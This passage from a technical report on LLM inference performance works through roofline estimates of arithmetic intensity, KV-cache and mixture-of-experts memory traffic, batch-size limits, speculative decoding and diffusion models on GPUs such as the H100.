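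| Attention output weights, decode | 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 |
| Attention scores, prefill | 128 | 128 | 128 | 43 |
| Attention scores, decode | 1 | 128 | cached tokens | 1 |

The H100's ridge point at 16 bits is 295, so the weight multiplications are compute-bound in prefill and far below the ridge in decode. They become compute-bound in decode too when the batch is large enough for 2*b* ÷ *w* to equal the ridge point. On the H100, that takes 295 requests at both 16 and 8 bits, the same threshold that *How fast can an LLM go?* gives. This approximation is a little too low for small matrices. With 4,096-by-4,096 weights, the full formula gives 345.

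### Bytes per weight

A 16-bit weight takes 2 bytes and an 8-bit weight takes 1. A 4-bit weight takes slightly more than half a byte, because 4-bit formats group the weights into blocks and store an 8-bit scale factor with each block. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format has 16 numbers per block and the MXFP4 format has 32 (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *NVFP4-MLA*), so they use 4.5 and 4.25 bits per number. Llama 3 70B therefore takes 39.4 GB in NVFP4, compared with 35 GB at exactly 4 bits.

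The KV cache can have a different format from the weights, and so can parts of the cache. Ni and colleagues stored DeepSeek-R1's cache in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, using 21,960 bytes per token compared with 35,136 at 8 bits. The cache shrank by a factor of 1.6 rather than 2 because the scale factors take up space, and because they stored a second 4-bit number to correct the rounding error in the most sensitive tenth or so of the values.

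Storing weights in fewer bits also lowers the batch size at which a program becomes compute-bound, if the chip still multiplies at 16 bits. The H100 reaches its ridge point at a batch size of 83 requests when it expands NVFP4 weights to 16 bits on the chip.

### How the size of fast memory sets the traffic

Large matrices often cross the memory interface more than once. Two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices and their product take up 403 MB at 16 bits, while the H100's L2 cache holds 50 MB. Programs therefore divide the result into square tiles and keep one tile in fast memory while they stream in the rows and columns it depends on. With tiles 4,096 wide, which take up 34 MB, the program reads each input matrix twice and writes the result once. That makes five matrix-sized transfers instead of the minimum of three, which lowers the intensity from 2,731 to 1,638.

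A tile *t* numbers wide takes in *t* numbers from each input matrix at every step and uses them for *t*² multiplications and *t*² additions. That is 2*t*² FLOP for 2*t* numbers, or *t* ÷ *w* FLOP per byte. If fast memory holds *S* numbers, *t* can be at most √*S*, so

**intensity from tiling ≈ √S ÷ w**

Hong and Kung proved in 1981 that intensity cannot grow faster than the square root of the fast memory's size, whatever the order of the operations. Their bound applies to the ordinary method of multiplying matrices, which uses *mnk* multiplications. *Deinsum* (2022) credits them with the first lower bound of this kind on memory traffic.

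*Red-blue pebbling revisited* (2019) sketches the proof, which divides the calculation into pieces that each use 2*S* input values. At most *S* of these can already be in fast memory when a piece starts, so the program has to load at least *S* more. Three *x*-by-*x* blocks, one from each matrix, share *x*³ multiplications, so a piece that uses about 2*S* numbers from each matrix contains at most (2*S*)^1.5 multiplications. The program therefore does at most about 2.8√*S* multiplications per number loaded.

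Later proofs narrowed the gap between this limit and what tiling achieves. *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication* (2017) cites a proof that the minimum traffic is about 1.84*mnk* ÷ √*S* numbers when the matrices are much larger than fast memory. Tiling moves about 2*mnk* ÷ √*S*, which is within 9% of that minimum, so better software could reduce the traffic only slightly.

Doubling the intensity thus takes four times as much fast memory, which is consistent with Kung's 1986 result on balanced processors. Large multiplications on HBM chips need only a small part of the cache. A tile of 590 by 590 numbers, or 0.7 MB, is enough to reach the H100's ridge point. In decode, a larger cache doesn't help unless it can hold the weights from one pass to the next.

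### FlashAttention changes only the bytes

In prefill, attention multiplies matrices that are not weights. For a prompt of *n* tokens, each attention head (one of many parallel copies of the calculation) compares *n* queries with *n* keys to produce *n*² scores. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which the head uses to take weighted averages of the *n* values. With vectors of width *d*, the head's two matrix multiplications take 4*n*²*d* FLOP.

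A simple program runs the three steps separately. It writes the scores to memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the result and reads it again for the last multiplication. FlashAttention, published in 2022, processes the keys and values in blocks and never sends the scores to HBM. The difficulty is that softmax needs the whole row. The algorithm gets around this by keeping a running maximum and a running sum, and rescaling its partial result whenever the maximum changes. The table gives the counts for one head with 4,096 tokens, a width of 128 and 16-bit numbers:

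| Method | FLOP | Bytes to and from HBM | FLOP per byte | H100 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 8.6 billion | 138 million | 62 | 208 TFLOP/s |
| FlashAttention | 8.6 billion | 4.2 million | 2,048 | 989.5 TFLOP/s |

FlashAttention performs the same number of operations apart from the rescaling, but it cuts memory traffic by a factor of 33, which moves attention from memory-bound to compute-bound. This traffic count assumes that each query, key and value crosses the HBM interface once. The program reads the keys and values many times, but those of one head take up only 2 MB, so the L2 cache can serve the repeated reads.

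Kiyawat and colleagues classify attention in prefill as memory-bound on the H100. Their intensity of 43 includes writing the attention scores to memory and reading them back, so their conclusion applies only to software that does this.

Attention is easy to overlook when counting FLOP because it adds few for short prompts. For Llama 3 70B and a prompt of 1,024 tokens, *How fast can an LLM go?* counts 142 trillion FLOP for the weights and 2.75 trillion for attention, or 2% extra. The ratio of attention to weight FLOP rises with prompt length. At 128,000 tokens, attention takes 2.4 times as many FLOP as the weights, or half that if the program skips the pairs in which a token would attend to a later one.

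### Attention in decode

In decode, each head has one new query per request. For every cached token, the head performs 2*d* FLOP to compute the score and 2*d* to add the weighted value to its result. The key and value together are 2*d* numbers, or 2*dw* bytes. In most recent models several query heads share one stored key-value head, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. With *g* query heads per key-value head,

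**intensity = 4dg ÷ 2dw = 2g ÷ w**

The formula doesn't include batch size or context length because each additional request (with its own KV cache) or cached token adds FLOP and bytes in the same proportion.

Llama 3 405B has 128 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so *g* is 16 and the intensity at 8 bits is 32 FLOP per byte. This assumes the software reads each key and value once for all 16 query heads that share it. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) makes the same assumption. If the software read them separately for each query head, the intensity would drop to 2.

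DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1, uses multi-head latent attention. For each token, a layer stores a compressed vector of 512 numbers and another 64 that encode the token's position. All 128 query heads share these 576 numbers, and the 512 serve as both key and value. Each head performs 2 × 576 FLOP for the score and 2 × 512 for the value. At 8 bits, the intensity is

**128 × (2 × 576 + 2 × 512) ÷ 576 ≈ 484 FLOP per byte**

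*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) gives 512 for the same model. Its formula counts all 576 numbers in the value step, although the 64 position numbers belong only to the key. Ni and colleagues calculate 484.

Several newer designs fall between these two models. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) proposes two of them. In grouped-tied attention, one stored vector supplies the value and half of the key. Grouped latent attention splits the latent vector into parts that different chips can hold. The model Step-3 uses multi-matrix factorisation attention. According to *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), the intensity of this design is deliberately a little below the ridge point of most chips, to leave room for smaller number formats and for predicting several tokens at once.

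| Attention design | FLOP per byte, 16-bit cache | FLOP per byte, 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|
| One key-value head per query head | 1 | 2 |
| Grouped-query, 8 sharing (Llama 3 70B) | 8 | 16 |
| Grouped-query, 16 sharing (Llama 3 405B, Qwen3 MoE) | 16 | 32 |
| Grouped-tied, 16 sharing | about 32 | about 64 |
| Multi-matrix factorisation (Step-3) | 64 | 128 |
| Grouped latent, two parts, 128 heads | about 128 | about 256 |
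| Multi-head latent (DeepSeek-V3) | 242 | 484 |
| Multi-head latent, four tokens per pass | 967 | 1,934 |

The last row is for multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts the next few tokens and then checks all of them in one pass. One read of the cache serves all four positions, so the intensity is four times as high.

Patel and Singh's conclusion that this part of decode is memory-bound at any batch size therefore depends on the model and the chip. It holds for grouped-query attention on all the HBM chips whose ridge points appear above. Latent attention at 16 bits is compute-bound on Rubin, because its intensity of 242 is above the chip's 16-bit ridge point of 208. At 8 bits its intensity is 484, below the ridge point of 911, so it is memory-bound. With four tokens per pass it is compute-bound again, and Ni and colleagues point out that in this case shrinking only the stored cache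 to 4 bits cannot make it faster. Multiplying in 4 bits as well made their attention program 1.3 to 2.8 times as fast as the 8-bit version.

### Higher intensity is not always faster

Latent attention gets its high intensity partly by doing more arithmetic. Ni and colleagues compare it with a grouped-query design that has 128 query heads and 8 key-value heads, and count 3.56 times fewer bytes but 4.25 times as many FLOP. Its intensity is 15 times as high, but on a memory-bound chip attention becomes at most 3.56 times as fast.

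On a chip with a low ridge point, the extra arithmetic can make it slower. *GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) presents a model that can use the same weights to run from either the compact latent vectors or keys and values expanded into eight groups. The paper compares the two on NVIDIA's H800, with a ridge point of 295, and its H20-3e, with a ridge point of 31. The table gives the FLOP and bytes for one cached token in one layer at 16 bits, and the resulting roofline times.

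| Method | FLOP | Bytes | FLOP per byte | Time on H800 | Time on H20-3e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 278,528 | 1,152 | 242 | 0.34 ns | 1.88 ns |
| Expanded | 81,920 | 5,120 | 16 | 1.53 ns | 1.07 ns |

The latent method is 4.4 times as fast on the H800, and the expanded method is 1.8 times as fast on the H20-3e. In measurements on single chips, the same method was faster on each chip. The comparison changes again when several chips share the model, because each chip then needs its own copy of the latent vectors.

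### Designs that need their own count

In some 2026 models, not every layer reads the whole cache. Kimi-K3, for example, uses latent attention in only 24 of its 93 attention layers. The other 69 keep a running state that does not grow with the context, so the cache formula applies only to the 24 latent-attention layers.

DeepSeek-V4 compresses its cache and reads only parts of it. A small component called an indexer scores the cached entries at 4 bits, and attention then uses the highest-scoring ones. The byte count has to include what the indexer reads as well as the entries it selects. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for a context of a million tokens, the cache is about 2% the size of the cache in a 16-bit grouped-query design with eight key-value heads. This is the storage size, and the traffic per token can be lower still because attention skips most entries.

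*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 8 billion weights per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode, because most prompt tokens skip much of the calculation in the second half of the layers. Using the decode figure for both phases would double the predicted FLOP of prefill.

### A whole decode step

Adding the weights and the cache together gives the intensity of a complete decode step. Singh's formulas for a model without experts are

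**FLOP = b × (2P + 4Lhds)**

**bytes = Pw + 2bLcdsw**

where *P* is the number of weights, *L* the number of layers, *h* the number of query heads, *c* the number of key-value heads, *d* the width of a head and *s* the number of tokens in each request's context. (Singh allows different formats for the weights and the cache.) Only the cache term of the byte count grows with the batch.

For Llama 3 405B at 8 bits, with 32 requests of 131,072 tokens each, multiplying by the weights takes 810 billion FLOP per request and attention takes 1,082 billion. The total for all 32 requests is 60.5 trillion FLOP. The chip reads 405 GB of weights and 1,082 GB of cache, so the intensity is about 41 FLOP per byte.

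Davies and colleagues calculated such intensities for three models at 8 bits. Their table includes:

| Context (tokens) | Llama 3 70B, batch 1 | batch 32 | Llama 3 405B, batch 1 | batch 32 | DeepSeek-V3, batch 1 | batch 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 1.99 | 59.26 | 2.00 | 62.83 | 1.37 | 7.74 |
| 4K | 2.09 | 51.64 | 2.06 | 61.04 | 1.44 | 10.05 |
| 16K | 2.47 | 36.92 | 2.29 | 55.59 | 1.73 | 19.06 |
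| 64K | 3.82 | 23.88 | 3.19 | 45.47 | 2.90 | 52.10 |
| 128K | 5.25 | 20.31 | 4.30 | 40.57 | 4.46 | 89.83 |

The paper's text gives 41.56 for Llama 3 405B at batch 32, but its table gives 40.57. The text also gives 8.51 for DeepSeek-V3 at a context of 1K, but the table lists that figure for 2K.

With short contexts, the Llama models have intensities close to 2*b* ÷ *w*, which is 2 at batch 1 and 64 at batch 32. As the context grows, the cache makes up more of the traffic, so the intensity rises at batch 1 and falls at batch 32, moving towards the value for attention alone, which is 16 for the 70B model and 32 for the 405B model. Singh shows that the short-context and attention values are equal when the batch size equals *g*, if the weights and the cache have the same format, so the context length then has no effect on intensity.

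Batching therefore helps less when contexts are long. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits and 128,000 tokens, the intensity is 2.6 at batch 1 and 8.0 at batch 8, and it stays below 11.3 at any batch size. Singh concludes that no realistic storage format makes decode compute-bound, but the argument uses grouped-query models, and latent attention on Rubin is a counterexample.

DeepSeek-V3's intensity rises with context at both batch sizes, because its attention has much higher intensity than its weights. But the low values at short contexts come partly from how Davies and colleagues counted the experts.

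### Mixture-of-experts models

In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, each token passes through 8 of 256 experts. A chip has to read an expert's weights if at least one request in the batch uses that expert. Suppose every expert is equally likely to be chosen. One request then misses a given expert with probability 1 − 8/256, and all *b* requests miss it with that probability to the power *b*. The expected number of distinct experts in use is

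**256 × (1 − (1 − 8/256)^b)**

Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or 44 million weights. Over 58 layers, the experts add up to 654 billion of the model's 671 billion weights. The remaining 17 billion serve every token. One token thus uses about 37 billion weights, and the formula gives the traffic for larger batches at 8 bits:

| Batch size | Distinct experts per layer | Weights read (GB) | FLOP per byte | Same, for a model without experts |
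|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 37 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 8 | 57 | 164 | 3.6 | 16 |
| 32 | 163 | 434 | 5.5 | 64 |
| 128 | 252 | 660 | 14.4 | 256 |

The table leaves out the KV cache. At batch 32, the chip already reads almost two thirds of the expert weights, but uses each expert it reads for only 1.6 requests on average. Once a batch uses all the experts, each one serves *b* ÷ 32 requests, so the expert weights have an intensity of *b* ÷ 16 at 8 bits. On the H100, they become compute-bound at about 9,500 requests, 32 times the threshold for a model without experts.

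Real models use some experts more than others. A batch therefore uses fewer distinct experts than it would with even use, so the chip reads fewer weights, but the heavily used experts have more work. Some unevenness arises even by chance. In simulations by Davies and colleagues where every expert was equally likely to be chosen, the busiest expert had three times the average load at batch 64.

Davies and colleagues count the bytes as if the chip read all 671 billion weights at every step, whatever the batch size. In their FLOP formula, they likewise assume that each expert processes at least one token, so for batches of up to 32 they count the arithmetic of all 256 experts. These assumptions make little difference at batch 128, where the chip reads 98% of the weights anyway, but at batch 1 the byte count is 18 times too high.

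Counting only the bytes that a token needs raises the predicted speed more than 15-fold. For eight chips with 4 TB/s each, Davies and colleagues predict 52 tokens per second for a single user. Reading 671 GB at the combined 32 TB/s takes 21 milliseconds, which would be 48 tokens per second, or 52 if a terabyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes instead of a trillion. Reading only the 37 GB that the token needs takes 1.2 milliseconds. With the paper's own allowances for synchronisation and for choosing experts, that gives about 800 tokens per second.

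The 800 is an upper bound because it assumes that all eight chips share the reading equally. Davies and colleagues place whole experts on particular chips, so with eight experts chosen at random, some chips would read two or three while others read none. Their byte count would suit a system that loads every expert before the token's experts are chosen. But a system can also wait for the choice and read only the selected experts. The paper's finding that no HBM3 hardware reaches 1,000 tokens per second per user on this model depends on loading every expert.

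*How fast can an LLM go?* makes the opposite simplification and assumes that the number of active weights determines an MoE model's speed. This is correct for counting FLOP at any batch size, but it is correct for counting bytes only at or near batch size 1.

### Common counting errors

Counting too many bytes can put a measurement above the roofline, which exposes the mistake. Counting too few is harder to notice, because the measurement falls below the roofline and the software looks inefficient. Repeating the measurement with different batch sizes and context lengths helps distinguish a low byte count from inefficient software, because inefficient software is usually slow across a wide range of both, while most counting errors grow or shrink with one of them.

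| Error | Effect on the count | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a multiplication and addition as one FLOP, with a peak that counts two | Half the FLOP | Compute-bound programs never get past 50% of the prediction; memory-bound run times are unaffected |
| Leaving out the KV cache | Too few bytes | The prediction is good for short contexts and increasingly too fast for long ones |
| Charging one KV cache to the whole batch | Too few bytes | The prediction is good for one user and too fast for many |
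| Taking the cache at its final length for every token | Too many bytes | Long answers finish sooner than the bound allows |
| Charging all experts to a small batch | Too many bytes | A single user's speed exceeds the bound |
| Charging only the active weights to a large batch | Too few bytes | The prediction becomes too fast as the batch grows, by up to 18 times for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Counting attention scores as HBM traffic when the software uses FlashAttention | Too many bytes | Prefill of long prompts exceeds the bound |
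| Leaving out the scale factors of 4-bit weights | 11% too few bytes in NVFP4 | A steady gap wherever the weights dominate the traffic, and none at 8 or 16 bits |
| Mixing binary and decimal units | 7% for gigabytes, 10% for terabytes | The same gap in every memory-bound measurement |

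## Predicting token speed and throughput on one chip

A decode step lasts at least as long as the slower of its two parts, moving the bytes and doing the arithmetic. When contexts are short, nearly all the bytes are weights. For that case, on a single chip and with a model without experts, Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives this formula for the time per step:

**token latency = max(bytes per weight × weights ÷ bandwidth, 2 × weights × batch size ÷ peak FLOP/s)**

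Every user gets one token per step. User speed is therefore 1 ÷ latency, and system throughput, the total for all users, is batch size ÷ latency.

This section uses Llama 3 8B at 16 bits on an H100 with 80 GB of HBM as its running example. The model's 8 billion weights take up 16 GB. Reading them takes 16 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 4.8 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 209 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

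### The balancing batch size

A larger batch adds arithmetic but no weight traffic. The two times are equal at a batch size that Erdil calls b*. The number of weights appears in both terms and cancels out:

**b\* = bytes per weight × peak FLOP/s ÷ (2 × bandwidth)**

For the H100 at 16 bits, this gives the same 295 requests as the intensity formula.

| Batch size | Reading weights (ms) | Arithmetic (ms) | User speed (tokens/s) | System throughput (tokens/s) |
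|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.78 | 0.016 | 209 | 209 |
| 64 | 4.78 | 1.03 | 209 | 13,400 |
| 295 | 4.78 | 4.77 | 209 | 61,800 |
| 590 | 4.78 | 9.54 | 105 | 61,800 |

Each additional request raises throughput without slowing the others until the chip is handling b* requests. Further requests leave throughput unchanged and reduce every user's speed. Erdil therefore recommends sending any requests beyond b* to another chip with its own copy of the model.

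A chip that falls short of its peak FLOP/s reaches the compute limit at a smaller batch, so *SpecSearch* (Yildirim, Zeyrek and Chen, 2026) multiplies b* by an efficiency factor. It lists a b* of 29 for NVIDIA's RTX 5090 and 31 for AMD's MI300X, while the data-sheet figures give 117 and 247. The lower values imply that decode reaches only 25% of peak FLOP/s on the RTX 5090 and 12.5% on the MI300X.

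### Adding the KV cache

For longer contexts, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, add the KV cache to the memory term:

**step time ≥ max((weight bytes + batch size × cache bytes per user) ÷ bandwidth, batch size × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP/s)**

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads of width 128, so its key-value cache takes up 131 kB per token at 16 bits. A context of 8,192 tokens needs 1.07 GB. The weights leave 64 GB of the H100's memory free, enough for 59 users with contexts of that length. The last column of the table uses Erdil's rental price of $2 per H100-hour and leaves out the cost of prefill.

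| Users | Bytes read per step (GB) | Step time (ms) | User speed (tokens/s) | System throughput (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1 | 5.1 | 196 | 196 | $2.83 |
| 8 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 136 | 1,090 | $0.51 |
| 16 | 33.2 | 9.9 | 101 | 1,615 | $0.34 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 15.0 | 67 | 2,129 | $0.26 |
| 59 | 79.4 | 23.7 | 42 | 2,491 | $0.22 |

Every added user now slows down the others. Going from 1 user to 59 raises throughput almost 13-fold but cuts each user's speed by a factor of 4.6. Most of the saving is reached by 16 users, when the cost is down to $0.34 and each user still gets 101 tokens per second.

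An operator who has promised each user a certain speed can use the same calculation to find how many users one chip can serve. At 100 tokens per second, each step can take at most 10 milliseconds. The H100 can read 33.5 GB in that time. The weights account for 16 GB, which leaves enough for the caches of 16 users.

### What more memory would change

The 59 users are far short of the b* of 295 users, whose caches would need 317 GB. Memory capacity limits how many users can share one reading of the weights, and so how close the chip can get to its compute limit.

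But in this example, more capacity alone would not make decode compute-bound. The H100 can read 54 MB, the cache of about 400 tokens, in the 0.016 milliseconds it takes to do one token's arithmetic. If contexts are longer than that, each new user adds more reading time than arithmetic time, and decode stays memory-bound at any batch size. With contexts of 1,024 tokens, for instance, decode is still memory-bound at 476 users, the most that memory can hold, even though that is well above b*. So b* is only a reliable threshold when the cache is small compared with the weights.

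A hypothetical H100 with twice the memory and the same bandwidth could serve 134 users with 8,192-token contexts. Throughput would rise by only 13%, to about 2,800 tokens per second, and each user's speed would halve to 21 tokens per second. Doubling the bandwidth instead would double both throughput and each user's speed.

Storing the weights and the cache at 8 bits also makes room for 134 users on the real H100. Throughput then rises to about 5,600 tokens per second, but each user's speed stays at 42 tokens per second because the chip still reads its whole memory at each step. Once memory is full, user speed is roughly bandwidth ÷ capacity, regardless of the model. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a page of personal notes, calls capacity ÷ bandwidth the natural step time and puts it at around 20 milliseconds for many generations of HBM.

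Serving software also needs some memory. If it reserves 10% of the H100's 80 GB, the number of users at 16 bits falls from 59 to 52. Yildirim and colleagues predicted this kind of limit, the maximum number of concurrent requests, to within 0.6% on their two chips.

### Prefill and ordinary training

The latency equation also works for prefill if the batch size counts tokens instead of requests. A prompt of 8,192 tokens is then a batch of 8,192, far above b*. Multiplying by the weights takes 131 trillion FLOP, and attention takes another 18 trillion if the software skips attention to later tokens. At peak speed, the chip does this arithmetic in 150 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds. A single prompt longer than about 300 tokens makes prefill compute-bound.

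*Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (Atmer, Yao and colleagues, 2025) simulated one layer of GPT-3 on an accelerator with 2 TB/s of bandwidth. Arithmetic accounted for nearly all of the prefill time and less than 20% of the decode time. Raising the clock rate above 600 MHz continued to speed up prefill but had no effect on decode.

Because prefill and decode need different resources, serving software can add part of a new prompt to each decode step, which is called chunked prefill. *How fast can an LLM go?* sets the chunk size at 295 tokens minus the number of users in decode, or 236 in the example with 59 users. This is conservative when the cache is large. A step in the example takes 23.7 milliseconds, but decode arithmetic takes only 1.2 milliseconds, which leaves time to process more than 1,000 prompt tokens. However, chunking adds memory traffic because each chunk has to read the cache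 of the chunks before it. If the software splits an 8,192-token prompt into eight chunks, it reads the first chunk's cache seven more times.

Ordinary training resembles prefill because the whole text is available from the start. The forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight and token, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about 4. For 8,192 tokens, the example model needs 393 trillion FLOP, which takes 397 milliseconds at the H100's peak, while reading the weights twice, once per pass, takes under 10 milliseconds. (Training this model normally requires several H100s, because gradients and other values stored during training need more memory than the weights do.) Updating the weights at the end of a step is memory-bound, but it happens only once per batch, and batches usually contain far more than 8,192 tokens.

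### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates many answers, called rollouts. A scoring program grades them, and a training step then adjusts the weights. The training step is compute-bound, like other training, but generating the rollouts is decode.

Rollouts often take up most of the time in a reinforcement learning (RL) step. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%, with the highest share for long outputs. In the systems measured, training waits for the rollouts to finish. One round of rollouts for a 32-billion-weight reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *SortedRL* (2026).

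Li and colleagues compared how the training and decode steps respond to a larger batch. In their roofline calculation for a model with 110 billion weights, a batch 32 times larger makes the training step take 32 times as long but the decode step only 2.32 times as long. Their measurements show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In one RL run, four times as many rollouts took 68 seconds instead of 39. In another, doubling the batch increased the time for the weight update from 101 to 209 seconds.

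Higher rollout throughput doesn't always make learning faster. In Li and colleagues' second run, raising the batch from 1,024 to 8,192 answers cut the time to reach a target score from 11.9 to 8.4 hours. At 16,384 answers, the time rose to 14.7 hours because the model then needed 60% more answers in total.

Rollouts also differ in length. *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes how the batch shrinks as shorter answers finish, until a few long ones determine when the step ends. On the example H100, the last remaining user would get 196 tokens per second instead of 42, but the chip's total throughput would also be 196, or 8% of what it delivered with 59 users.

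### Speculative decoding

When decode is memory-bound, the chip could process several tokens per user for each reading of the weights. The difficulty is that each token depends on the one before. Speculative decoding gets around this by guessing:

1. A fast drafting method proposes the next *k* tokens.
2. The large model processes all of them in one pass, as it would a short prompt.
3. The software accepts the proposed tokens up to the first rejection, and the large model supplies one more token itself.

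The acceptance rule keeps the probabilities of all outputs the same as in normal decoding. If the large model accepts each proposed token with probability α, the average number of tokens per pass is (1 − α^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − α). Drafting takes time too. If proposing one token takes a fraction *c* of a normal decode step, the formula in Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *Speculative Decoding*, is

**speedup = (1 − α^(k+1)) ÷ ((1 − α)(1 + kc))**

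With α = 0.8 and three drafted tokens, a pass produces 2.95 tokens on average. If *c* is 0.05, the speedup is 2.6.

This formula assumes that checking four positions takes no longer than generating one token, which is only true while the pass is memory-bound. With short contexts, four positions per request bring the H100 to its compute limit at 295 ÷ 4 ≈ 74 requests. Beyond that the gain shrinks, and even with free drafting it is gone at

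**break-even batch size = b\* × tokens produced per pass ÷ (k + 1)**

which is 218 requests here. Above 295 requests, speculative decoding would run at 0.74 times the normal speed, because the chip spends a quarter of its arithmetic on positions that yield no token.

Long contexts change this result because all four positions share one read of a user's cache. With 59 users and 8,192-token contexts, checking needs 4.8 milliseconds of arithmetic in a 23.7-millisecond step, so the full gain is still available when memory is full.

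### Measured gains

Drafting methods differ in accuracy and in the computation they need. EAGLE adds a small layer that drafts from the large model's internal results. DFlash drafts a whole block of tokens at once. Multi-token prediction (MTP) uses drafting layers that were trained as part of the original model. The table combines results from Yildirim and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026). A gain below 1 is a slowdown.

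| Method | Model | Chip | Gain (batch size) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFlash, 256-token outputs | Qwen3-4B | RTX 5090 | 3.50× (2), 1.21× (32), 0.76× (64) | Yildirim and colleagues |
| EAGLE, 3 tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | H100 | 1.73× (1), 1.21× (128) | Liu and colleagues |
| EAGLE-3, tree of 21 tokens | Qwen3-8B | H100 | 1.85× (1), below 1× (64) | Liu and colleagues |
| EAGLE-3, 3 tokens | Llama 3.3 70B | B200 | 1.90× (32) | Abramovich and colleagues |
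| MTP, 3 tokens | DeepSeek-R1 | 8 B200s | 1.45× (32) | Abramovich and colleagues |
| MTP, 3 tokens | Qwen3-Next | 8 B200s | 1.20× (32) | Abramovich and colleagues |

The Llama 3.1 8B result is close to this section's example. At a batch size of 128, each pass processes 512 positions and needs 8.3 milliseconds for arithmetic, compared with 4.8 milliseconds for reading the weights. The short-context equation therefore predicts that the gain of 1.73 will shrink to about 1.0. The measured gain was 1.21, possibly because the equation omits cache reads, which also slow normal decoding.

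Proposing more tokens helps only at small batch sizes. The tree in the third row, which contains several alternative continuations, raised the number of tokens per pass from 2.25 to 2.92 on average, but it also raised the number of drafted tokens to check from 3 to 21. *JS²* (2026) reports slowdowns at high load on two older NVIDIA GPUs even when the system drafts only one token.

Output length also matters. Yildirim and colleagues found that with outputs of 2,048 tokens instead of 256, DFlash was still faster than normal decoding at 128 concurrent requests. This fits the calculation for long contexts. Under a 15.7 GiB memory limit, however, the drafter reduced the space for the KV cache by 27%.

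In RL, speculative decoding speeds up only the rollouts. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight reasoning model on 32 GPUs. Drafting three tokens cut generation from 134 to 87 seconds per step, making it 1.54 times as fast, but the whole step became only 1.35 times as fast. Drafting five tokens made generation slower than normal decoding, even though each pass produced more tokens.

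### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, the extra positions in a pass may need experts that the chip would otherwise not read, which reduces the gain. If DeepSeek-R1 uses its experts evenly, going from one to four positions per request raises the weight traffic of a batch of 32 from 434 to 660 GB at 8 bits, a factor of 1.52. Abramovich and colleagues measured 2.55 tokens per pass, so the gain should be at most 2.55 ÷ 1.52 ≈ 1.7. They measured a gain of 1.45.

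At larger batches, the extra positions checked in speculative decoding add little memory traffic, because normal decoding already reads nearly all the experts. The batch would also need thousands more requests to reach the compute limit. Speculative decoding can therefore remain useful at batch sizes where it would slow down a model without experts.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models generate a block of tokens together. They start with random tokens and revise the whole block over several passes. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 25.2 billion weights, of which it uses 3.8 billion per token. It revises blocks of 256 tokens in about 12 passes and produces 19.74 tokens per pass on average. On an H100 with a single request, a pass takes 13.56 milliseconds:

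**19.74 tokens ÷ 13.56 ms ≈ 1,456 tokens per second**

Gemma 4, the model it is derived from, generates 204 tokens per second on the same chip, or 303 with MTP.

A DiffusionGemma pass handles 256 times as many tokens as a Gemma 4 decode step but takes only 3.2 times as much GPU time. Much of the extra time goes into reading about 84 experts per layer instead of 8. If the tokens in a block used all experts equally, the pass would have read all 128, so they evidently tend to share experts. The 1.52 calculated for DeepSeek-R1 may be too high for the same reason.

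The gain disappears at moderate batch sizes. DiffusionGemma processes 256 ÷ 19.74 ≈ 13 token positions for every token it produces, while Gemma 4 processes one. If both models were compute-bound and equally efficient, DiffusionGemma would have about a thirteenth of Gemma 4's throughput. In DeepMind's measurements, Gemma 4 overtakes DiffusionGemma in throughput at around 32 concurrent requests, though DeepMind had not yet optimised DiffusionGemma's software for batches larger than one.

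Diffusion also changes the answers, unlike speculative decoding. DiffusionGemma scores 73.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 82.3% for Gemma 4.

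## Extending the prediction to many chips

Llama 3 405B takes up 405 GB at 8 bits per weight, so its weights alone need six H100s or two Rubin GPUs. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, needs nine H100s. Operators often use more chips than the weights require because each chip adds memory bandwidth. The way the software divides the model determines how much of the extra bandwidth benefits a single user.

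### Tensor and pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different chips. A token goes through the first chip's layers, then the second chip's, and so on. With a single user, only one chip works at a time, so the pass takes as long as it would on one chip with enough memory for the whole model. Tokens from other users can keep the remaining chips busy, which raises throughput but not user speed.

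Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the chips, so they all work on the same token at once. Eight chips then read the weights eight times as fast as one. But each chip ends up with only part of a result that the next step may need in full, so the chips have to stop and combine their parts. They usually do this with an all-reduce, which adds up the partial results and gives every chip the total.

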